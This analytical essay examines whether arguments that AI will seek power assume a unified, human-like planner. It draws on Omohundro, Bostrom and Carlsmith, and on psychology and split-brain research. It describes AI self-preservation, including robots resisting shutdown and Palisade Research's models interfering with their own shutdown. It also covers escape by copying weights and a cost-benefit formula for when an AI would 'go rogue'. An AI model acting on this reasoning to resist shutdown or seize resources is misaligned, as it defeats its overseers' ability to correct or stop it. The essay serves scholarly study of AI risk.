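# Do arguments that AI will seek power assume a human-like unified agent?

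## The argument that AI would seek power, and the charge of anthropomorphism

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, serve a very wide range of ultimate aims, so capable agents will pursue them. It supports one of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. According to this argument, an AI system could end up competing with people for control even if it did not hate them and had not been instructed to dominate them. Control helps achieve nearly any aim, so a system with nearly any aim would have a reason to seek it. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the argument in 2008, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in an often-quoted sentence in 2012. Critics reply that the argument treats a machine as a kind of person.

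A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of people who want very different things from life but all file tax returns, because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most final goals. *Power* in this debate means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing capacity, technical skill and continuing to exist all add to it.

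### The chess robot and the list of convergent goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) begins with a chess-playing robot and argues that, without special precautions, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, explains the reasoning most simply. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so by its own standard of value, any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low, and an action that prevents this scores higher. The robot takes the actions that score highest, so it acts to prevent shutdown.

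That reasoning does not depend on chess. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot has a reason to collect them. A faster algorithm would improve all its later play, so it has a reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to protect its current goal. Omohundro points out that if an arsonist reprogrammed a book-loving system to burn books, the system would go on to work against everything it had valued. An exchange on Econlib (2016), an economics website, contains the stock example of an AI's indifference to people. A paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, does not hate anyone, but people consist of atoms that it could use, and leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

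Bostrom's list has five entries, each with exceptions that popular retellings tend to drop.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Exact copies could carry on the work |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self works for the goals it has then | Others will deal only with an agent that changes its goals, or storing an elaborate goal costs too much |
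| Better thinking | Better decisions reach the goal more often | Good advice is at hand, or thinking takes too much time and effort |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more | Development costs more than it returns |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computation serve almost any goal | The agent cannot exploit them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Omohundro's list is nearly the same, with one large addition. He expects self-improving systems to resolve conflicts among their own preferences until they behave like the rational agent of economic theory. So he argues for part of what critics accuse him of assuming, whether or not his argument succeeds.

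### What would help, and what a system will do

Bostrom's definition of his thesis contains two claims. He writes that certain things would raise the chance of an agent reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims. Applied to power, the first is the *usefulness claim*, that power would help achieve most final goals, and the second is the *pursuit claim*, that capable AI systems will in fact seek power.

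The usefulness claim can be true of a system even when the pursuit claim is false. If winning counts as an ordinary chess program's goal, then staying on is useful for that goal, because the program can't win games while it is switched off. But chess programs do nothing to protect their power supply, because they search only over moves on a board, and nothing in that search represents the power supply.

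Omohundro gives both advice and predictions without commenting on the difference. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) addresses a chess player who cannot play when switched off and concludes that "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". In the 2008 paper, Omohundro writes that the robot *will* resist. "Should" gives advice to anything with that goal, while "will" predicts what a particular machine does. The prediction follows from the advice only if the machine reliably does what would be good for its goal.

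Power can be useful for a goal without an AI seeking it, so the argument also needs a premise about the agent. Roughly, the system has a final goal, can foresee how its actions bear on that goal, and chooses whichever action it expects to serve the goal best. Omohundro includes this in his definition of an intelligent system, which pursues its goal by "taking actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish that goal". Bostrom reaches a similar premise by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He says a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons and so to act on them. Even given this premise, the agent will seek power only if it expects that to serve its goal better than the alternatives, after weighing the disadvantages. A robot that can win its tournament by playing well may gain nothing from breaking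 into other computers.

One of Bostrom's footnotes shows how much the argument depends on the premise. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without limit after making them. It could use the resources to check the count repeatedly, because every check slightly raises the probability that the job is done. This reasoning applies to an agent that maximises expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and has no better use for its time, but not to one that stops once the count looks right. The two agents have the same goal and behave differently only because they use different rules for choosing what to do.

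Later authors often state only the usefulness claim. Thorstad cites definitions by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Bales, all of which define instrumental convergence by what would be useful. He also distinguishes a much stronger thesis, the *catastrophic pursuit claim*, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he doubts that the leading arguments establish it. An AI system that reserved more computing time than its task required would be a small piece of evidence for the pursuit claim but would barely support the catastrophic one.

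### Why Omohundro and Bostrom think human psychology plays no part

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define anthropomorphism as the attribution of human-like properties, including intentions, motivations, agency and emotions, to non-human things. They add that a psychological description of an AI system need not be a mistake. In the dispute over power-seeking, the word is an accusation, so it needs a narrower sense: attributing human traits to something without independent evidence that it has them. Saying that a chess program hates losing is anthropomorphism in this sense, but saying that it looks six moves ahead is not, because anyone can inspect the search.

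Bostrom's paper opens with a section titled "Avoiding anthropomorphism", which borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive because human males do. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than the alien. The alien would at least have evolved, and would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI would have a reason to keep existing even without a survival instinct, because the counting would stop if it didn't. Bostrom objects even to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist.

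Omohundro and Bostrom argue from means and ends, not from instinct, so the most familiar objection does not answer them. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), published in Scientific American when LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist, argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. It suggests that if people had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance. Even if all of this is true, the sand-counting AI would still have a reason to seek power as a means to its goal.

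Other defenders of the argument also reject anthropomorphic reasoning. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject arguments that give AI human feelings, as well as those that assume it fits an old stereotype of what machines can't do. For example, they reject the claim that future AIs will want revenge for years of unpaid work, even though it would help their case.

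Omohundro is less careful about human comparisons. He likens his robot's behavior to that of "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and he imagines a system that feels nauseous at the thought of changing its own code. But these are illustrations, and no step of his derivation depends on them.

### A human kind of agent with alien goals

A better objection accepts all of this and concerns the agent that does the reasoning, not its emotions. The sand-counter's goal is thoroughly alien, but the sand-counter itself is a single decision-maker. It has consistent preferences, persists through time, plans far ahead and protects its goal from change. To the critic, this *unified planner* looks very much like a person, or like a person with perfect self-discipline. On this view, Bostrom removed human motives from the machine but kept a human form of agency. The complaint is serious because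 the argument depends mostly on that form of agency. Something that already makes long plans for one fixed goal needs little more to start protecting itself and gathering resources, so a critic can say that the argument assumes much of what it concludes.

Recent popular writing has moved towards this objection. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) attributes the fear of AI to the idea that machines have desires, since a machine that merely knows a lot frightens nobody, and then asks whether a machine can want things. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

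Defenders of the argument reply that "want" can describe what a system does, with no claim about what it feels. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long concerned with AI risk, uses the word this way and ties wanting to the ability to complete long tasks. The link is partly plausible, because a system that finishes a months-long project despite obstacles must have some way of staying on course. But staying on course towards one outcome is the trait in dispute, and the post calls its own point "almost tautological". The point therefore can't settle how much of the trait a given AI system has, or whether the trait outlasts the task.

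Bostrom's text relies less on a human-like, unified agent than critics suppose. He remarks that software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, so that a population of them would resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he thinks, it would be better to distinguish agents by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. His argument therefore doesn't require a lasting self, but it does require goals that survive these changes and planning to achieve them. Critics who charge him with anthropomorphism have to show that those assumptions are anthropomorphic.

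### Hidden, human-derived or false

The charge covers three complaints, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One version of the charge is that the argument relies on a unified planner without saying so. The texts give this mixed support. Omohundro states his definition of an intelligent system near the start of his talk, and Bostrom introduces the case for self-preservation by openly supposing an agent with a final goal "that extends some way into the future". But Bostrom moves from the claim that something is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it with only the word "implying", and definitions that mention only usefulness leave out the agent. Unstated premises are common. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, along with the reasoning behind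 each. For 76% of the conclusions, the reasoning rested on at least one premise that the speaker never voiced. Speakers left about 9% of factual premises unspoken but 40% of definitional ones, and "an AI is a thing that pursues goals" is a definitional premise. A hidden premise may still be true, and the remedy is to state and defend it.

Another complaint is that the assumption is *human-derived*, meaning that people expect a unified planner because they are used to people. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, makes a version of this point in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, where he traces the expectation of "a single, unified agent" to our experience of evolved organisms. Psychology gives the complaint some support. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and escape. They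 also report an evolutionary explanation for such habits, that mistaking a predator for a bush is far more dangerous than mistaking a bush for a predator. If people see agents whether or not any are there, their intuition that a powerful AI would be an agent is poor evidence that it would be, though the intuition could still be right. Omohundro cites a different source for his agent, the theorems of mathematical economics, although a critic may answer that economists had human choosers in mind when they proved them.

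The remaining objection is that the assumption, whatever its source, is false of real AI systems. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, applies this objection to the chess robot. The post argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so no amount of computing power could lead the program to pursue that goal by acting outside the space. This seems right for chess programs, and it explains why none of them tries to prevent being switched off. But it doesn't apply to the robot Omohundro had in mind, which he stipulated can model the wider world and act in it. The post also considers algorithms with a larger search space, which are the ones really in dispute. An AI system that can browse the web and run code has far more actions available than a chess program,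 but whether it uses them to pursue one lasting goal has to be settled by looking at its behavior rather than by definition.

Any one of these three complaints could be right while the other two were wrong. An author might take the unified planner from decision theory without saying so and still describe future AI correctly, in which case the assumption would be hidden but neither human-derived nor false. A company might openly model an AI on a diligent human employee and succeed in building one that keeps a single goal for years. That assumption would be human-derived, but it would also be stated and true. Or someone might state the premise openly and derive it from theorems that don't refer to human beings, and the premise could still be false of the systems people build.

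## Five properties of a unified planner

All three complaints are about the unified planner, and they are hard to judge as long as that picture stays in one piece. It combines five properties:

- *Unity*: a single process of decision settles what all of the system's parts and copies do.
- *Coherent preferences*: one utility function, which gives every outcome a number, fits all of the system's choices. No such function fits a system that always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's number would have to be larger than itself.
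- *Persistence*: the system continues to exist, and it carries over enough from earlier moments, such as memories or plans, for its later actions to build on its earlier ones.
- *A long horizon*: outcomes far in the future affect what the system does now.
- *Goal stability*: the system's final goals stay the same. Its instrumental goals can change whenever it learns something new.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. A person who writes a will cares about events after her death, so her horizon extends beyond her own persistence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for forty years has stable preferences but not coherent ones. Preferences can also be coherent without being stable. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that acts from compassion. Its preferences may be coherent today, but they lead it to replace its own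 goals.

A planner's horizon can be longer or shorter, and formal models often represent it with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and one a hundred steps away for less than 0.003%. Whether a horizon is long enough for power-seeking depends on how much time the system would need to gain power and then use it. An AI that could double its computing capacity in a minute could seek power with a much shorter horizon than one that had to found a company first.

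### A thermostat, a chess engine and an ant colony

A thermostat has several of the five properties, at least in part. It has only one switch, so no part of it can work against another. A utility function that peaks at the set temperature fits everything it does. It works for years, although it retains little from one moment to the next except its setting, and its "goal" stays the same until somebody turns the dial. It clearly lacks a planning horizon, because it reacts only to the present temperature. It also does nothing to stop people from turning the dial, because it has no model of the world.

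A chess engine looks ahead, and it will give up its queen for a checkmate ten moves later. It may divide its search among dozens of processor cores, but they all contribute to one choice of move. Its goal doesn't change during the game. Within chess, the engine is close to being a unified planner, yet it does nothing to keep itself switched on. The five properties describe what makes a planner unified, but the argument for power-seeking also requires the planner to search over plans using a model of the world that includes itself and some ways of gaining power.

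No ant makes decisions for its whole colony, not even the queen. Yet colonies store food, defend their nests and fight neighbors for territory, and a colony can outlive many generations of its workers. Behavior that looks like power-seeking therefore doesn't require a unified agent. This is only weak support for instrumental convergence, because natural selection explains the behavior without any means-ends reasoning. Colonies that gathered more food left more descendants. But the example does undermine the inference that a system without a central decision-maker won't accumulate resources.

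### What counts as one AI system

The five properties are hardest to apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up such a model. To answer thousands of users at once, a company loads copies of the weights onto many machines and starts a separate run for each conversation. Anyone asking whether "the AI" has the five properties must therefore first say whether they mean the weights, one copy of them, or a single run.

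The weights persist for months and don't change between updates, but they decide nothing until someone runs them. A single run has a task and makes decisions, but it usually ends with the conversation. A *persona*, meaning a character with apparent motives that the model has learned to enact, may be the same in every conversation, which gives the runs similar goals even though they don't make decisions together. The model together with its tools and memory files can persist much longer than a run, because one run can read the notes that another left. But this system may also include several different models, which makes its unity doubtful. A critic who says that a language model forgets everything and a defender who says that it works on projects for weeks may both be right, if the critic means a single run and the defender means the model with its tools and memory files.

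*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a practical problem for the law. It imagines a user in 2030 who lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service running on another company's model, and works with a group of small, cheap agents that examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because some part of this group had entered default passwords and used a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and it is hard to say which AI did it, or even how many AIs there were.

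The paper distinguishes *thin* identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from *thick* identification, which sorts AI entities into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Thick identification is close to looking for unified planners. Arbel and his co-authors think the law will need both, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their AI agents do, and a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either one misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, leaving Betty free to pursue success for both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and one in the second, even though both cases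 involve two bodies.

Whether ending a conversation counts as shutdown depends on which runs of a model share a goal. If they all share one, the other runs can keep pursuing it after the conversation ends. But if each run is an agent whose goal is to help its own user, ending the conversation ends the only agent with that goal. Arbel and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its old models, which the company made partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. The promise can reassure an AI only if what the company preserves shares that AI's goals. Copying the weights to an outside server raises the same problem. Some goals are *indexical*, meaning that the agent must achieve them itself. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve that goal when a friend climbs it. If an AI has indexical goals, an escaped copy's success might not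 count as achieving them.

There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. When the researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, interference became more common among the models that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but the result doesn't establish it. The added information also makes shutdown sound more serious, and a model could respond to that without treating its copies as itself in any settled way.

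Other difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed to count agents by their goals. An AI agent may receive new weights, new instructions and a new conversation over time until nothing of the original is left. Two copies may inherit different parts of an agent's memory. Researchers also can't yet read most of what the weights encode, so they have to infer goals from behavior, but two runs can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

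Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has changed how he counts AIs. He used to treat running copies as one agent if they shared an origin and worked for the same outcome, as long as that outcome could be described without referring to any particular copy. On that definition, your clones would be part of you if you were altruistic but not if you were selfish. In a 2025 essay he suggests a simpler rule, that each copy of the weights is one AI, but he admits that this also has odd results. A single exchange with a chatbot may use several copies of the weights, yet it seems wrong to say that the user was talking to several AIs.

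Bostrom proposes counting agents by their goals for some purposes, but doing so in this debate risks circularity. If an agent is defined as a bundle of processes with coherent goals, then AI agents have coherent goals by definition, and we still don't know whether a particular product contains no such agents, one, or fifty. Arbel and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they don't assume that AI systems already come in distinct units. They propose creating the units through "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people would own and AIs would run. An AI in charge of a corporation's money and computing capacity would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and corporations that chose badly would go out of business. Under this proposal, competition for resources would produce unity and coherence, whereas the usual argument starts with a coherent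 agent and infers that it will want resources. The proposal is untested, and people would still have to manage AIs that have goals and protect them.

### Which instrumental goals need which properties

Bostrom's argument that an agent will try to survive requires that the agent's goal concern some later outcome and that its further actions make that outcome more likely. The outcome doesn't have to be years away. Arbel and colleagues repeat a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and fetching coffee takes only a few minutes. The argument doesn't require unity either, because ten thousand runs of one model could each resist interruption without knowing about the others. It does require the agent to expect to keep roughly the same goal, because surviving would do little for its current goal if it later pursued a different one.

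In the case of goal protection, stable goals are partly a conclusion of the argument, though critics often list them among its assumptions. An agent has a reason to protect its goals when something might change them. It needs only to judge the future by its current goals and see that its later actions will matter. If this reasoning works, the agent's goals become more stable.

Better thinking, better technology and more resources all take effort now and bring benefits later, so the planner's horizon has to be long enough to cover both. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers for extra capacity might help in principle, but the AI may not have time.

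| Instrumental goal | What it needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | A later outcome that depends on this system's further action, and roughly the same goal afterwards | Unity; a horizon of years |
| Keeping the same final goals | A later outcome that depends on what the system does after the change | Goals that are already secure |
| Better thinking | Enough later decisions to repay the cost, by a system that keeps the improvement | Unity |
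| Better technology | Time to develop it and benefit from it | Persistence, if others will use it for the same goal |
| Resources | Time to acquire and spend them, by the system or a successor with the same goal | Unity |
| Taking control from humanity for good | A long horizon, a plan that holds together, and either unity or coordination among many systems | A single system |

Fully coherent preferences don't appear in the table because none of these goals requires them. A system with inconsistent preferences about music could still reliably prefer finishing its task to leaving it unfinished, which is enough to give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Incoherent preferences matter when they affect the relevant decision, for example when a system acquires computing capacity in the morning and gives it away in the afternoon.

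Unity matters much more in the last row. A single copy is "coordinated with itself" by default, as Carlsmith puts it, but separate copies have to be able and willing to work together. They may do so because they share a goal or have struck a deal, though a deal leaves less for each of them. Carlsmith also considers AIs that go rogue without coordinating. Anyone who predicts a disaster of that kind has to explain why so many systems would go rogue at about the same time, before people could correct the first ones. The usefulness claim and small-scale versions of the pursuit claim therefore don't require unity, but the catastrophic pursuit claim needs either unity or an explanation of what would replace it.

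### Conditions stated in the open

Carlsmith's essay sets out what an AI would need in order to go rogue, by which he means seeking or keeping power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He sorts these requirements into agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require, first, that the AI can search over plans, choose among them by some criterion and carry them out. Planning also has to drive the behavior in question. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects on the world. The AI also has to stick to its plan long enough to complete it, and its search has to include plans for gaining power, which takes a fairly good understanding of the world. The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about causing some outcome, and that it cares over a period long enough to gain power and use it.

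Even an AI that meets all of these conditions may have no good reason to go rogue. Carlsmith compares its position to that of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks her chances are about even. Success would bring her $10 million and a life on the run, and she would have to lie and steal to get it. Failure might mean arrest, and she may be quite happy in her job. An AI's choice has the same parts. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance of success, *A* the value it places on the power it would gain, *I* its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, *F* its dislike of failing, and *S* the value of its best alternative. In simplified form, going rogue is the better choice only if

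*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *I* is 2, *F* is 6 and *S* is 3. With an even chance of success, the left side is 1, so the AI does better to leave things as they are. If success is certain and the AI can find a route to which it has no objection, the left side rises to 10. Failure then no longer matters, and any *A* larger than *S* is enough. The formula is tidier than Carlsmith's own account, which assumes only that the AI gives more weight to more likely outcomes, not that it strictly calculates expected value or has a consistent utility function.

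These conditions are weaker than the five properties of a unified planner. Carlsmith does not list unity, and he treats the number of AIs involved as a separate question. He does not require coherent preferences or permanent goals, only that the AI not abandon or undermine its plan before completing it. A long horizon is the only one of the five properties he requires outright, and the one he is least sure AIs will have. He thinks existing AI agents meet most of the agency conditions, and the condition of caring about outcomes, "at least in weak forms", but he finds it harder to tell whether their search includes rogue plans or whether their horizons are long enough. He sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the unlimited future, since customers don't ask for as much money as possible over all time. They may ask for help growing a company over five years, but a long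 task does not by itself give a system a long-range goal. He also allows that training could produce a longer horizon by accident, for instance if an AI learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future.

An argument in this form seems to state its assumptions about the agent openly. Carlsmith says that by "AI agents" he will usually mean systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions or come close, with horizons of more than about a month. His reason for expecting such systems is that companies are trying to build AI assistants and employees that can carry out long, complicated projects. This reason does draw on a human model, because an employee is a human role. But if companies succeed, the resemblance will be a real feature of their products. A critic has to argue that companies will not succeed, or that useful systems can do without these properties. Carlsmith himself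 thinks people could get a great deal of valuable work from AIs that lack some of them.

The charge of concealment still applies to the definitions that mention only usefulness. The word "agent" also creates a risk, because companies now use it for many products. A reader can accept a conclusion about Carlsmith's agents and then apply it to any product called an agent, without checking whether the product meets the conditions.

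Carlsmith thinks the older literature left an important assumption unexamined, though it concerns how easily an AI could take over rather than whether its mind is human-like. Much of that literature concentrates on a superintelligent AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes. In this special case, failure and inhibitions drop out of the formula, and a slight preference for power is enough. Without that assumption, the step from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seek it" needs a detailed account of the AI's options and motives. He thinks discussions of AI risk have tended to neglect this, and he says he somewhat neglected it in his own 2021 report on power-seeking AI.

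## Whether human beings are unified planners

Critics who call the unified planner human-like assume that people are unified planners. Psychologists, brain scientists and philosophers have found a good deal of evidence that people are not, or are only partly so. If that is right, the idea of a unified planner did not come from observing people, and the critics need a different way to describe what is wrong with it.

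### Prices that contradict choices

Coherent preferences are the easiest of the five properties to test, because a single utility function must rank two options the same way however anyone asks about them. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people in two ways about pairs of bets with about the same average return. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

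In the first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing pairs of bets and picked the one they preferred from each. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If they had been careless, the opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, would have been about as common. It appeared in 3.1% of the responses, while the predicted contradiction appeared in 42.5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, which inflates the price of long shots, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

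In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They gave each answer three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. Six always reversed in the predicted way and five sometimes did. The experimenters then tried to talk these eleven out of it, if necessary by describing a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains money from anyone with such preferences. Suppose a man prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. He buys the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, and sells that for $4. He has lost $3 and again holds no bet, so the trader can repeat the process. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change any.

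The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested the result with experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted despite their changes of method, as Collins and James (2015) recount, although Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996. The effect is not limited to students, since Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

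All this is strong evidence against the idea that one utility function describes a person's choices. We can infer less from it about decisions where one option is much better than the other, because the experimenters matched the bets closely in value and built the pairs to bring out the contradiction. The same students would presumably have chosen $100 over $10 however they were asked, and an agent needs only a preference that lopsided to want more resources. Nine of the eleven students also changed an answer once they saw the problem, so they seem to have regarded consistency as a standard they had failed to meet.

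### Preferences that change as a reward comes near

An agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 per day values a reward of 100 in four days at 65.6 today, so it prefers that reward to 50 now. Moving both rewards ten days further away shrinks both values by the same proportion, so the agent still prefers the 100. Such an agent may be impatient, but it never changes its mind just because time has passed.

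The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people and other animals discount along a hyperbola instead. A reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days has the value

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. The table applies this formula, with *k* = 0.5 per day, to a choice between 50 and a reward of 100 that always comes four days later.

| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
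|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |

Ten days ahead, this person plans to wait for the 100. Two days before the 50 arrives she is indifferent, and when it is in front of her she takes it. She has learned nothing new and her formula hasn't changed. Her preference shifts because four extra days matter much more when added to a short delay than to a long one. Standard utility theory rules out this kind of reversal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's book, illustrates this with the novelist John Cheever. Under the standard theory, if at noon he prefers whiskey to a productive evening, he prefers it at every other time too.

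There is better evidence for these switches than for the exact curve. Ainslie reports that non-human animals reverse their preferences as the hyperbola predicts, but that human subjects did not always do so. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a study whose plan a journal reviewed in advance, describes reversals as common in everyday life and in the laboratory. It adds that earlier tests had not supported the model's predictions, possibly because the experimenters ignored that a reward's size affects how steeply people discount it.

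In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described such a person as containing two parties, a far-sighted "planner" and a "doer" who wants gratification at once. According to Ainslie, the planner spends much of its effort keeping the doer from giving in. It can commit early, while the larger reward still looks better, for example by having the bank move money into savings on payday. It can also decide about many occasions together. Suppose the choice in the table comes up every ten days. If the person considers only the first choice, she takes the 50. But if she treats it as settling nine such choices, the nine rewards of 100 are worth 75.0 to her now and the nine rewards of 50 only 74.5, so she waits. She still discounts just as steeply, but now follows a rule that ties today's choice to the later ones.

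People can still plan despite being time-inconsistent, and the inconsistency gives them a reason to restrain their future selves. This resembles how Omohundro and Bostrom expect an AI to protect its goals, except that a perfectly consistent agent would need protection only from others.

### One decision-maker or two after brain surgery

Some evidence about whether people are unified comes from surgery for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere also produces speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a famous patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but had no idea why. Many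 textbook writers concluded that the operation leaves two conscious agents in one head.

Pinto and colleagues (2017) reopened the question in *Split brain* by testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Neither patient could compare a picture on the left with one on the right, so their perception was divided. But both could tell when something appeared anywhere in view, and they recognised its location and identity far more often than chance would predict. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. On the textbook account, the speaking hemisphere should have had no information about objects on the left.

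Researchers from both sides of the dispute then wrote the 2020 review together. They agreed that perception in these patients is largely split, but that the patients still seem to select and control their responses in a unified way under certain conditions. Deeper connections that the surgeon spares might carry information between the hemispheres, or each hemisphere might have some control over the hand on its own side. The hemispheres might also signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which the researchers call cross-cueing. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not settle whether such a patient has one mind or two.

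Results from a newer group of patients fit the textbook account of split-brain patients more closely. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. When an experimenter touched one of them, TJ, on a finger, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand in all 26 trials. When she had to show the matching spot on her other hand, she was right in 4 of 30 trials, no better than guessing. A fourth patient, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the corpus callosum in place, got all 10 cross-hand trials right and showed no division on any test. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, also used brain scans and found widespread communication between the hemispheres in patients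 with only a small part of the corpus callosum left.

Bekir and colleagues see no sign of unified action in their three patients and suspect that cross-cueing explains Pinto's results. But some of their tests consisted of three trials or fewer, and the experimenters stopped others early to spare the patients frustration. Two of the researchers, Michael Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz, had also proposed the cross-cueing explanation. One of the three patients followed spoken instructions with his left hand almost perfectly, although his speech was in the left hemisphere. *Visual integration across fixation*, from Pinto's side, reports that a split-brain patient could still combine the two halves of a scene deliberately, though not automatically.

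Most of this dispute is about consciousness, but whether someone is a unified planner depends on how they make decisions. De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that would test decisions directly. The patient would silently choose one of four options by imagining the activity assigned to it, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly chose different options, the patient would contain two decision-makers.

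Even that result would show little about people with intact brains, except that their unity depends on communication between parts of the brain. The case of the patient with a centimetre of remaining fibres suggests that a narrow connection can be enough to maintain that unity. Patients with complete cuts mostly behave ordinarily around other people and report feeling unchanged, although nobody has observed their daily lives systematically. If some of them do contain two decision-makers, the two coordinate well enough to live as one person.

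### Philosophers on the unity of a person

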